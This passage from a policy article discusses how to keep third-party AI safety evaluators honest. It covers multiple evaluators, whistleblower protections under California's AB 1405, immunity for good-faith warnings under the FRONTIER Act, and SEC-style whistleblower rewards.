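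More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 suggesting a milder remedy. They asked developers to give several evaluation groups the same access as the developers' own safety staff, and to rely on evaluators who keep full editorial control. Inventing a result would be riskier with several evaluators, because the others might contradict it. But all of them would still want the developer to invite them back. In laboratory research, advisers became more biased when they knew that the client had a second adviser.

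### Protecting people who disclose

Colleagues are often the first to know about a false report, as a graduate student was in the Fernandez case. Under AB 1405, evaluators may not stop employees from reporting violations to the agency, the attorney general or the state's labour commissioner, or retaliate against those who do. The protection covers employees who have reasonable cause to believe that the evaluator has broken the law, even if they are mistaken, but not those who make up an accusation. Protecting employees would raise the chance of detection, *p*, at lower cost than most other measures. If five people in a firm know that a result is false and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 41%. If protection raises each person's chance to 20%, that becomes 67%.

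Evaluators also need protection from developers, which the laws provide less consistently. A developer that disliked a warning could sue for breach of confidentiality or defamation, or end the contract. Because reports under the FRONTIER Act go straight to the government, a confidentiality agreement could hardly stop an evaluator from sending one. But the bill's immunity covers only claims over losses from a catastrophe that has happened, so a developer could still sue over a false alarm. Lawmakers could extend the immunity to any warning given to a regulator in good faith, and withdraw it from evaluators who knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true.

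Industry would probably reply that good faith is easy to claim, and that a mistaken warning could delay a product worth billions of dollars. Limiting the protection to confidential reports to a regulator would partly address these objections, because officials could check a warning before acting on it, but it would disappoint safety advocates who want the public to know about such warnings. Under the July text, the developer redacts and publishes the evaluator's report, although the under secretary can review a redaction if she, the federal attorney general or a participating state attorney general thinks it is too broad.

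Lawmakers could also pay whistleblowers. The SEC gives them between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in successful cases with penalties above $1 million. Neither California nor the FRONTIER Act could fund such rewards from fines on dishonest evaluators, because none of the three texts provides for any.
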